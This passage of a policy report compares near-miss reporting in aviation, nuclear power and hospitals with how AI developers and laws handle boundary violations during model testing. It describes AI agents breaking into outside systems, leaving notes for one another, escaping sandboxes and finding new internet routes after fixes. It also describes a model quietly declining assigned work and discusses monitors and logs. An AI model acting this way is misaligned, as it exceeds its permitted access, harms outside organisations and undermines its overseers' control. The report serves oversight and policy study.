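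For now, calculating p for every fetched page would waste effort. Developers could instead group minor breaches by cause and rerun a few from each group. If any rerun ends in an attack on an outside system, the whole group should go above the cut-off.

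## How aviation, nuclear power and hospitals report near misses

Other dangerous industries have spent about fifty years collecting reports of minor events and searching them for warning signs. The table compares four of their reporting systems. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and operates alongside mandatory accident reporting.

| | US aviation (ASRS) | EU aviation | US nuclear power | Hospitals in England |
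|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Anything that seems unsafe, except accidents and crimes | Listed events that may pose a significant risk; anything else is voluntary | Listed events, including faults that could have disabled a safety function | Anything that harmed or could have harmed a patient; only serious cases are compulsory |
| To whom | NASA, which does not regulate aviation | The employer, then an aviation authority | The regulator | A national health service database |
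| How fast | Within ten days, to qualify for a waiver of penalties | 72 hours for the person, 72 more for the employer | One, four or eight hours by telephone; 60 days in writing | Serious cases without delay; no single deadline for the rest |
| Protection for the reporter | No names; limited waiver of penalties | No names; no punishment for honest mistakes | The company reports under its own name; a separate rule bars retaliation against staff | No staff names in the national data |
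| What the public sees | Anonymous reports and a newsletter | Yearly totals and trends | Individual reports that name the plant | Totals and safety alerts |

### Aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The crash led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976.

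The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but does not run it. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and it recognised that its power to punish would discourage reporting, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA therefore receives the reports and removes the names. The FAA promises not to use the reports in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime, and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality (FAA, 2021).

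The FAA can still act on a violation it learns about from another source. According to NASA, a pilot who has already filed a report can then avoid the penalty, but only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has not been found guilty of another in the past five years. This gives people a selfish reason to report honest mistakes quickly.

Aviation workers filed an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. In 2023 NASA received more than 100,000 reports and issued 243 alerts, or roughly one for every 400 reports (AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). NASA also publishes a searchable database and a monthly newsletter of excerpts, which gets about 1.5 million reads a year according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026). NASA now runs a similar system for railways (NASA's *Supporting Statement*).

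Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and some serious incidents. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) also makes it compulsory to report many near misses. It covers any event that "if not corrected or addressed, could endanger" an aircraft or a person, but it requires reports only of listed kinds of event that may pose a significant risk, and only from named groups such as captains, maintenance engineers and air traffic controllers. Employers must run a voluntary reporting system for everything else. If an employer finds a safety risk in a report, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally finish the analysis within three months.

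The regulation also requires a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes but can be punished for gross negligence or deliberate violations. In practice, this protection has been uneven. The European Commission (2021) found that 11 member states had failed to appoint a body to enforce it, and only 4 of 31 industry representatives at a workshop knew whether their country had such a body.

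### Nuclear power

The NRC sets shorter reporting deadlines for more serious events. Under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant has one hour to report an emergency and four to report, for example, an unplanned automatic shutdown. It has eight hours to report a fault that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job, even if the system wasn't needed at the time. After the first report, the operator must keep the NRC informed until the event ends and immediately report any plant behaviour it does not understand. A similar follow-up requirement for AI testing could have covered the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another, but only after the company had reported a related event, such as the takeover of its package server.

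Two exemptions limit the number of reports. A single broken component doesn't have to be reported if its backup was working, and neither does a safety system that starts up as part of a planned test. The second exemption resembles the distinction between a capability result and a boundary violation, because a capability result is also something the test called for.

The current eight-hour and 60-day reporting limits date from a rule of October 2000 (NRC, 2003). The NRC aims to cut reports of events with little or no safety significance. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme uses the written reports.

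The closest match to AI testing may be the rule on cyberattacks against nuclear plants. Plants must notify the NRC within one hour of discovering an attack that damaged a safety or security function, and within four hours of discovering one that could have done so but didn't (FindLaw). They must also record weaknesses in their own cyber defences within 24 hours, which is in effect a separate and much lower threshold for recording.

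The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. Level 0 means no safety significance, Level 1 is an anomaly, Levels 2 and 3 are incidents, and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Ratings depend on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of defence remained. An event that hurts nobody can therefore reach Level 3 if no safety provisions were left. Countries generally share information about events at Level 2 or above with the IAEA.

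This suits test breaches much better than the harm-based scales proposed for AI, which put nearly all such breaches at the lowest level. The fetched manual page would probably be at Level 0. AISI's incident also caused no known harm, but it would be well above Level 0, since there was little except human vigilance to stop the agent.

### Hospitals in England

England and Wales launched the National Reporting and Learning System in 2003. England replaced it with Learn from Patient Safety Events, and the old system closed in 2024. Staff file more than two million reports a year, and about 70% describe events that caused no harm. Hospitals have a separate legal duty to tell patients about incidents that caused them moderate harm or worse, much like the duty to warn an account's owner.

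Such large numbers of reports can reveal dangers that no single hospital would recognise. Rutter and colleagues (2014) searched the reports for deaths and severe harm linked to the cement that surgeons use in some hip operations. They found 62 cases over about seven years, or roughly one for every 2,900 operations, so a surgeon could work for years without seeing one.

However, the national safety agency had already issued an alert about bone cement in 2009, and three-quarters of the deaths in the study occurred after that alert. The system found the hazard, but either hospitals didn't follow the advice or the advice didn't work well enough.

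Two million reports are also far from a complete record. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) compared one English hospital's routine reports with the notes from about 1,000 admissions. The reporting system had picked up only 5% of the incidents that harmed patients.

The other bottleneck is reading the reports. Clinicians individually reviewed reports of death and severe harm, but there were far too many other reports to review this way. Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had copied aviation's enthusiasm for collecting reports but not enough of the investigation that makes them useful. An AI developer that sent an authority a report every time a model fetched a manual page would probably repeat this mistake.

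### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. A misleading water-level reading made the operators think the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing it. The reactor was at only 9% power, the operators worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes, and the fuel was undamaged.

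Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wrote in February 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell operators when they could safely turn off the pumps. Another department objected to the proposed instruction on technical grounds, and the company had not settled the matter a year later.

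On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same company. The operators again cut back the emergency pumps. This time the reactor was at 97% power, and more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. About half the core melted.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and that the company had not told its customers. The event had been recorded, the regulator knew about it, and an engineer had analysed it correctly, but the people who needed a short instruction never got it.

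This case is the most useful historical one for AI developers because they also share suppliers, such as Irregular. A report to an authority about one of Irregular's environments would help its other customers only if someone passed the warning on to them.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026), reported that investigators found the helicopter was on a published route along the river. Even at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an aeroplane landing on one of the runways.

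Several databases contained evidence of the danger. The table combines the NTSB's figures with an early breakdown in Michigan Public (2025). The two counts of 85 match by coincidence.

| What somebody counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Helicopters and aeroplanes within about one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
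| Of those, within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Aeroplanes within 1,000 feet of helicopters on two published routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 |
| Of those, within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |

These figures also show how much a count depends on its definition. There was no standard measure of "too close". *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that the first estimates conflicted with later ones. The NTSB has asked the FAA for an objective definition and a public database of close encounters.

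One FAA software system produced 874 preliminary reports of events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls during the same period. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. Often nobody had, because a helicopter pilot could say that the airliner was in sight and take responsibility for avoiding it. Reviewers of capture-the-flag tests could easily make the same mistake.

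The US transport secretary at the time, Sean Duffy, said of the FAA's records: "The data was there. It wasn't effectively analyzed" (WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025)). He was right about the databases, but controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without them. After a near-collision in almost the same place in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of the route, but their managers failed to act on the group's analysis. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used hotspots for movements on the ground.

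Information sharing also failed. According to Homendy, helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB now wants the FAA to tell everyone involved in such an event while the data is still available.

Fear of retaliation does not fully explain who filed reports in this case. Some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist described mandatory reports that nobody had filed. Yet controllers at the airport filed 520 voluntary reports between 2011 and August 2023. Army pilots felt comfortable raising concerns, but their brigade had filed no reports of near misses with other aircraft. The NTSB does not know why, but it cites research in which pilots blamed fear, the effort of reporting, and doubt that a report would change anything. Protecting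 reporters probably helps, but people also need a quick form and evidence that somebody reads the reports.

In 2023 the control tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they had one controller handle both helicopters and aeroplanes. One controller was handling both on the night of the collision. The NTSB also concluded that dropping the log entry had made supervisors less likely to consider the risk. An AI developer that requires a written reason for giving a test access to the internet might benefit in the same way, even if nobody reads the reason until later.

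### Does reporting near misses prevent accidents?

Near-miss reporting probably improves safety when somebody acts on the reports, but the evidence is weaker than the popularity of these systems suggests. Under the European aviation regulation, reports in the central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the law took effect, but many other things could have contributed to that. The European Commission says it can draw no firm conclusion about whether the law reduced accidents, though it concludes that the law did so "to some extent".

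The law's economic case is also weak. The evaluation puts benefits at 1.14 times costs and describes this as "considerably more benefits than costs". That 14% margin could easily disappear, particularly as few companies answered the questionnaire about costs. However, the law's extra cost is less than €100 a report, even counting both the national authorities' €7.7 million a year and the industry's estimated €15.3 million. This is far below the $2,000 assumed in the earlier calculation of a cut-off, although that figure was meant to include proper follow-up. National authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time for analysis.

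Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley offer better evidence in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They compared US airlines' records from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but found no improvement after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. This is discouraging for minor breaches that look harmless, such as the fetched manual page. It supports grouping such breaches by cause and rerunning some of them, which can reveal hidden dangers.

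A much older argument for recording minor events comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that cutting minor accidents would cut major ones in proportion. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, criticized the claim in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), partly because nobody can check the original records.

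Critics also point out that minor and major accidents can have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company treated its improving injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe. But the injury rate mostly reflected everyday accidents, and preventing falls does little to prevent explosions.

In a study of British railways, Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) argue that the ratio and the idea of shared causes are separate claims. They compared near misses with events that caused damage, injury or death, and found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency. Near misses can therefore be informative even without a fixed ratio. For AI tests, this means counting events that share a mechanism with a break-in, such as unintended internet access. But halving the number of fetched manual pages won't necessarily halve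 the number of break-ins.

Both rises and falls in the number of reports are hard to interpret. NASA regards its record numbers of reports as a sign of a healthy safety culture. When reports to another US aviation scheme fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation cautioned that staff might be taking part less (AIN).

Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to score better on measures of safety culture. Howell and colleagues (2015) studied nearly six million reports and found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate. Similarly, the AI developer that reports the largest number of minor breaches may only have the best monitors, so it would be a mistake to punish it for reporting more.

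Hospitals can't plant medication errors to see whether their staff report them, but AI developers could plant known breaches in stored transcripts and measure how many their monitors find. If the detection rate stays the same while reported breaches double, the tests have probably become more dangerous.

### What carries over to AI testing

*How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Kris Shrishak, 2023) recommends aviation as a model for reporting AI incidents. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023) gives a reason for caution: established safety methods require engineers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, and nobody has done this for general-purpose AI. This objection is weaker for testing than for released products, because someone designs each test environment and can write down its limits.

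Automatic logs are AI developers' biggest advantage. Around Washington, pilots reported about 18 close calls a year, while radar and similar data revealed thousands of encounters. A transcript is more like the radar data, so developers depend much less on anyone's willingness to report and more on what they choose to have the software flag and on the people who review the flags, which is where the FAA failed.

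People who report incidents still need protection. An engineer who discovers that they left a test connected to the internet has a reason to fix the setting without telling anyone. A developer could follow ASRS by promising not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported within a few days. Staff who notice strange behaviour, as OpenAI's internal team did in late May, need the same assurance.

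Anonymity is harder to copy because so few companies build frontier models. The European Commission found that readers could sometimes identify people in small organisations from the circumstances of an event, even after their names were removed. If a report said that an unnamed developer's agents had spent several days attacking a model-sharing platform, readers would know which developer it was. Named reports, as in nuclear power, are more realistic for serious breaches. For minor ones, a confidential body like those proposed for AI could combine several companies' figures.

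A small industry can also exchange lessons directly. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates lessons from plant events among its members. The companies had a strong incentive to share because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all nuclear companies. AI developers may be in a similar position after the summer of 2026.

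The older industries' deadlines are too slow for AI. OpenAI's agents wrote their first unexpected file on 20 April and broke into Hugging Face 82 days later. Under European aviation rules, OpenAI's final analysis would have been due after the break-in even if it had reported the file on the first day. The first telephone call to a nuclear regulator is a better example for AI developers to follow than the written report. Long-term trends are also less useful when a new model replaces the old one within months, but a fault in a shared server or a supplier's test environment can outlast several models.

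Models also search for gaps in their restrictions. When the FAA closed the dangerous part of the helicopter route, pilots didn't look for another way past the runway, but OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet within about a day of the July restart. Fixing a reported fault is therefore less reassuring in AI testing than in aviation, and a report should also include what the model was trying to get.

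Commercial secrecy is an obstacle, because a full transcript may reveal a company's methods or help an attacker. Airlines also guard their flight data, so ASRS publishes short accounts without the company's name. Most warnings between AI developers could be even shorter. After Anthropic's discovery in July, Irregular's other customers mainly needed to know that some of its supposedly offline environments had internet access.

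## What developers promise in their own safety frameworks

Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to warn its supplier's other customers. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its models. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their reporting rules mostly concern events other than minor breaches.

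### Capability thresholds, policy breaches and boundary violations

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to add stronger protections. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reached this conclusion because the model had done very well in tests, not because anything had gone wrong in them.

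A policy breach occurs when a company fails to follow its own framework. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its framework, Anthropic admitted several small breaches, none of which involved a model misbehaving. For example, one round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The policy's web page still lists these breaches (Anthropic, 2026).

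A boundary violation is something a model does. Fetching the manual page shows no new ability, since any model with a browser can request a page. It also doesn't break company policy unless the company has promised to run its tests offline.

One run can involve all three events. A model might escape, by a method nobody thought it could manage, from a sandbox the company had promised to strengthen. But promising to report one of these events doesn't commit a company to reporting the others. The table compares what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) require after each.

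| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a capability threshold | Discuss it in the next Risk Report; publish an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Review it internally; publish test results with major releases |
| The company breaches its policy | Investigate, keep a record and tell the board; a public notice is optional | Investigate and correct it |
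| A model violates a test boundary | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

### What Anthropic's policy covers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence. It sets thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research, but not for hacking.

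Anthropic's main duty under the policy is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover every publicly released model. It must also cover a model used only inside the company if that model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. These requirements don't apply to a model that Anthropic is only testing and has not yet put to use.

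This leaves a gap for the internal research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. Anthropic rates that model as roughly equal to Mythos 5, so it probably did not exceed earlier models by enough to require coverage.

A boundary violation can still appear in a Risk Report in two ways. Anthropic must include the evidence about a model's behaviour that it considered in judging the risk. It must also report "noteworthy" departures from the safeguards it described last time. If an earlier report had described the sandbox as cut off from the internet, the network gap behind the fetched manual page would be a departure from that description. Anthropic would decide whether it was noteworthy. The policy doesn't define the word or mention near misses.

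Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan comes closest to a recording threshold. The company intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by people and models. That would probably capture most minor breaches. But the policy lists the plan among the protections for AI that can automate research, a capability threshold that Anthropic says its models have not reached.

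Developers may also lack full records of outside tests. Anthropic (2026) says in its Transparency Hub that eligible outside evaluators access its models through settings that store no content. This protects the evaluator's secrets, but it could also leave the evaluator with the only full transcript of a breach, in which case a developer's promise to keep logs would not help.

### How Anthropic handles breaches of its own policy

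Anthropic lets staff report a suspected breach of its safety policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the executive responsible for the policy and at least one executive who does not answer to that person. If the report is about the responsible executive, a board member must be among the recipients.

Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any problems it finds and document the result. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including unfounded ones. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board and "may" also tell the public. The policy protects people from retaliation for reporting. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures.

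This is a good design, and much of it would suit boundary violations. The quarterly summary is especially useful because it includes reports judged unfounded, so the board could notice if managers were dismissing too many.

However, the channel covers breaches of only one document. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that the detailed version of these rules is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles breaches of the law and other misconduct under separate policies. AIWI reads the rules as allowing research partners and evaluation organisations to use the channel as well as staff, which would matter a lot for tests that outside firms build. Anthropic widened the channels in early 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

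An engineer who found the manual page in a transcript would have trouble using this system. Although the model broke a test's limits, the company probably hadn't violated its own policy, which contains no promise to keep tests offline. Even the break-ins at real companies may not have counted as violations.

Anthropic lists two other channels for staff, an emergency alert for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The manual page is not an emergency, so it would go to the forum, where no rule requires anyone to investigate it. OpenAI's team had a similar problem in late May, when it saw something much more serious.

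### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025. The framework focuses on three areas of ability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It applies to some systems that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, praises the update for covering the risk of misalignment during internal use, which the previous version hardly mentioned.

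Under OpenAI's framework, a new model or deployment that might reach a threshold triggers a review, and an internal safety group receives the results. The framework sets no level at which staff must record or report that a model has left its test environment. OpenAI announced its new escalation rules in its account of the Hugging Face incident rather than in the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, is also about capability levels that would be dangerous without extra protection. When it released an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would aim to share information with governments if a model reached such a level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This threshold is very high, and a model that read a stranger's mailbox during a test would fall far below it. The promise is also weak, because Google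 DeepMind said only that it would "aim" to share the information.

The 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a section on governance. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the new set of capability levels and stronger security standard but finds the governance section thin. It also says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

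The 2025 frameworks of Meta and xAI also deal with disasters. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level in its framework. xAI promised to notify law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including a loss of control. Neither promise would have applied to a model that made one unexpected network call.

Safety frameworks contain little about incidents partly because developers have started to address them in separate documents. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 mainly to satisfy California's law and other regulations, covers hacking, loss of control and the response to safety incidents. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May, covering California's law and the EU's code of practice. Using separate documents is sensible as long as the legal duties extend to minor breaches;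 otherwise, neither kind of document covers those breaches.

### What the August Risk Report disclosed

Companies can still publish information they never promised to publish, as Anthropic did in its 186-page second Risk Report, released on 14 August 2026. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted by The Next Web.

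The policy probably didn't require Anthropic to take those incidents into account. A Risk Report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, in this case 15 July, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all made their disclosures after that. Anthropic may include later information but doesn't promise that it will be complete. According to the security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test.

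Acting before the investigation finished seems right, since waiting would have left a reassuring rating in place for months. But Anthropic did not use a rule to set the new rating. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had changed the rating because of uncertainty. thezvi notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" appear to have no strict definitions, and leans towards "medium". Outsiders could not have predicted how many break-ins would change the rating, and they cannot say how many more would change it again.

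The report also covers much smaller events. It has an appendix of minor incidents and a section on failures in safety processes, where Anthropic described the unlogged agent that deleted other people's jobs. In another case, Anthropic had asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but quietly avoided inventing new ones, and staff found out three days later when someone read through its notebook. Anthropic published this case even though it caused no damage and crossed no network boundary.

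Anthropic reports some failures as rates. It tries to keep a model's written reasoning away from the system that grades it in training, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide things. For several models, it estimated how often the reasoning had reached the grading system anyway, with results ranging from 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Rates would also suit minor breaches, because readers could compare models without reading thousands of cases.

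Publication was slow, though. The contractors' biological-weapons filters came back on in April after an eleven-month gap, which the public learned about in August. In another case, Anthropic received a tip in April that contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The company cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and disclosed the episode four months later.

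The policy allows up to 30 days between a Risk Report's cut-off date and its publication, and another six months before the next report. An event on the day after a cut-off date can therefore go unreported for about seven months. This makes Risk Reports a reasonable place for yearly or half-yearly totals, but far too slow to warn another developer about a shared fault.

### The incident Anthropic left out

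Readers also can't easily tell what a Risk Report omits. Anthropic let an instance of Mythos 5 search the company's internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or concealed anything. After a 24-minute review, the model judged the draft candid on the whole, but objected that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment. It suggested publishing an abstract description of the incident.

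A Claude model is an unusual choice to review a report on Claude models, as the model acknowledged. But the example shows that the most informative incidents are not always published. Anthropic may have had a good reason for withholding this one. Its policy allows redactions for legal, commercial, privacy and public-safety reasons, and requires it to disclose that each redaction exists.

People inside the company can check some of this. At least 200 employees must receive the full text of each report, and they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received the full text, so fewer people can check now.

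Anthropic must commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also demand a review, but did not for the August report.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers automated research, along with some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. It is a point in the report's favour that Anthropic published it voluntarily, in enough detail for an outsider to find fault with it.

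### System cards

A system card describes one model and normally comes out when the developer releases that model. The April 2026 card for Mythos Preview shows how well system cards can work for disclosing minor events. Anthropic reported the sandbox escape, the unrequested posts about it, and how often the model had tried to get around network restrictions in training and how often it had succeeded.

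Those two rates are probably the best existing example of how to publish minor breaches. They separate attempts from successes, include a denominator, and cover behaviour during training, before the model had any users.

A summary can easily lose this kind of detail. In a separate risk report on the same model, Anthropic called it apparently the best-aligned model it had released, but acknowledged that it sometimes took concerning actions. Both statements may be true, but a reader who saw only the report's headline finding would have little idea how often the model tried to get past its restrictions.

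The weakness of system cards is that a developer may never write one for a model it doesn't release. The model that OpenAI says did most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research model, as was one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff heavily use an internal model that the company does not plan to release. The August Risk Report covers that model, but in less depth than a card would, and Anthropic had not run the full set of pre-release tests on the model.

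### Anthropic's promise of clear criteria

On 9 September, in its assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour beyond those in its system cards. It promised "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". This would fill much of the gap left by system cards and Risk Reports, because Anthropic could publish findings without waiting for a release or a half-yearly deadline. The promise included no severity threshold or start date.

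About a month later, Anthropic published an account of four less serious kinds of unintended action, which was the nearest thing to a first instalment. By publishing them, Anthropic set its reporting threshold well below a break-in, at least for actions that affect outside organisations.

But these cases don't give readers a clear criterion for publication. Some involved US government websites, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have published the same behaviour on a private company's site. They also can't tell whether fetching the manual page would qualify, since it affected an outside website only as any visit would.

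A usable criterion could be short. Anthropic might commit to describing, within a fixed number of days, every case in which a model gained access that an ordinary visitor would not have, and to publishing a count of all less serious cases. The manual page would add one to that count. Anthropic would need some exceptions to protect victims, but it already has a procedure for explaining redactions.

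OpenAI has moved in the same direction but has not announced a reporting threshold. In September it disclosed six further cases, including one in which uploads to public websites had begun about eleven months earlier, the previous October. A fixed deadline would have forced OpenAI to decide sooner whether to disclose those uploads. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of failures in its own safeguards.

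Outsiders have begun to keep their own lists of incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved some of both. None involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs.

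METR doesn't use harm as a criterion for its list, so the list can include events that the harm-based scales would rate at zero. It would still exclude the manual page example, unless the model knew it was supposed to stay offline. METR can list only events that someone has disclosed to it or to the public.

### Should developers set their own thresholds?

The best argument for voluntary thresholds is that developers can revise them quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. When it announced the first of these, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's shortcomings from more than two years of using it. It has found that fixed lists of controls are too rigid and that specific test methods go out of date. Reporting rules would have the same problems. For example, a rule written in early 2026 might well have covered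 sandbox escapes but missed agents that leave notes for one another.

Voluntary reports can also contain more technical detail than a regulator would know to ask for. thezvi criticizes much of the August report's reasoning but was glad to have it, because Anthropic revealed embarrassing failures it could have kept to itself. A company that expected a fine for each failure might report less. Voluntary rules can also become the model for binding ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

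The main argument against these frameworks is that a company can weaken its own standards when they become inconvenient. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace.

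One of Anthropic's thresholds used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop new biological weapons. In May Anthropic changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for rare human expertise. In August it reported that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording fits the danger better, and it may, but outsiders cannot tell this kind of correction from an excuse.

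In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI similarly said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would acknowledge the change publicly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is not much of a commitment anyway, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

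In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress say the company detected its break-ins too late and refused to give them information they had asked for. The complaint about detection is fair, but a legal duty to report would not have made Anthropic detect the break-ins sooner. The complaint about the refusal is stronger, because a company that sets its own rules can also decide which questions to answer.

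Anthropic doesn't defend self-regulation as a permanent arrangement. Its policy says it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether those justifications are good enough.

The two sides disagree less about minor breaches than they seem to. Speed and technical detail are good reasons to let developers decide how to describe and classify an event, but much weaker reasons to leave the reporting threshold unwritten. Anthropic already publishes a list of changes with each new version of its policy, which is how outsiders noticed that the biological-weapons threshold had moved. If it published its reporting criteria the same way, it could still raise or lower the reporting threshold within weeks, and outsiders would be able to see the change.

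## What the law requires to be reported

A developer can change its own reporting threshold, but several governments have set thresholds in law. California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models. These laws mostly define a reportable incident by the harm it causes, and violations during testing rarely cause much harm. A model can therefore break into a real company during a test and leave its developer with no clear duty to tell any of these authorities.

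### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which in practice means the largest ones. Their developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

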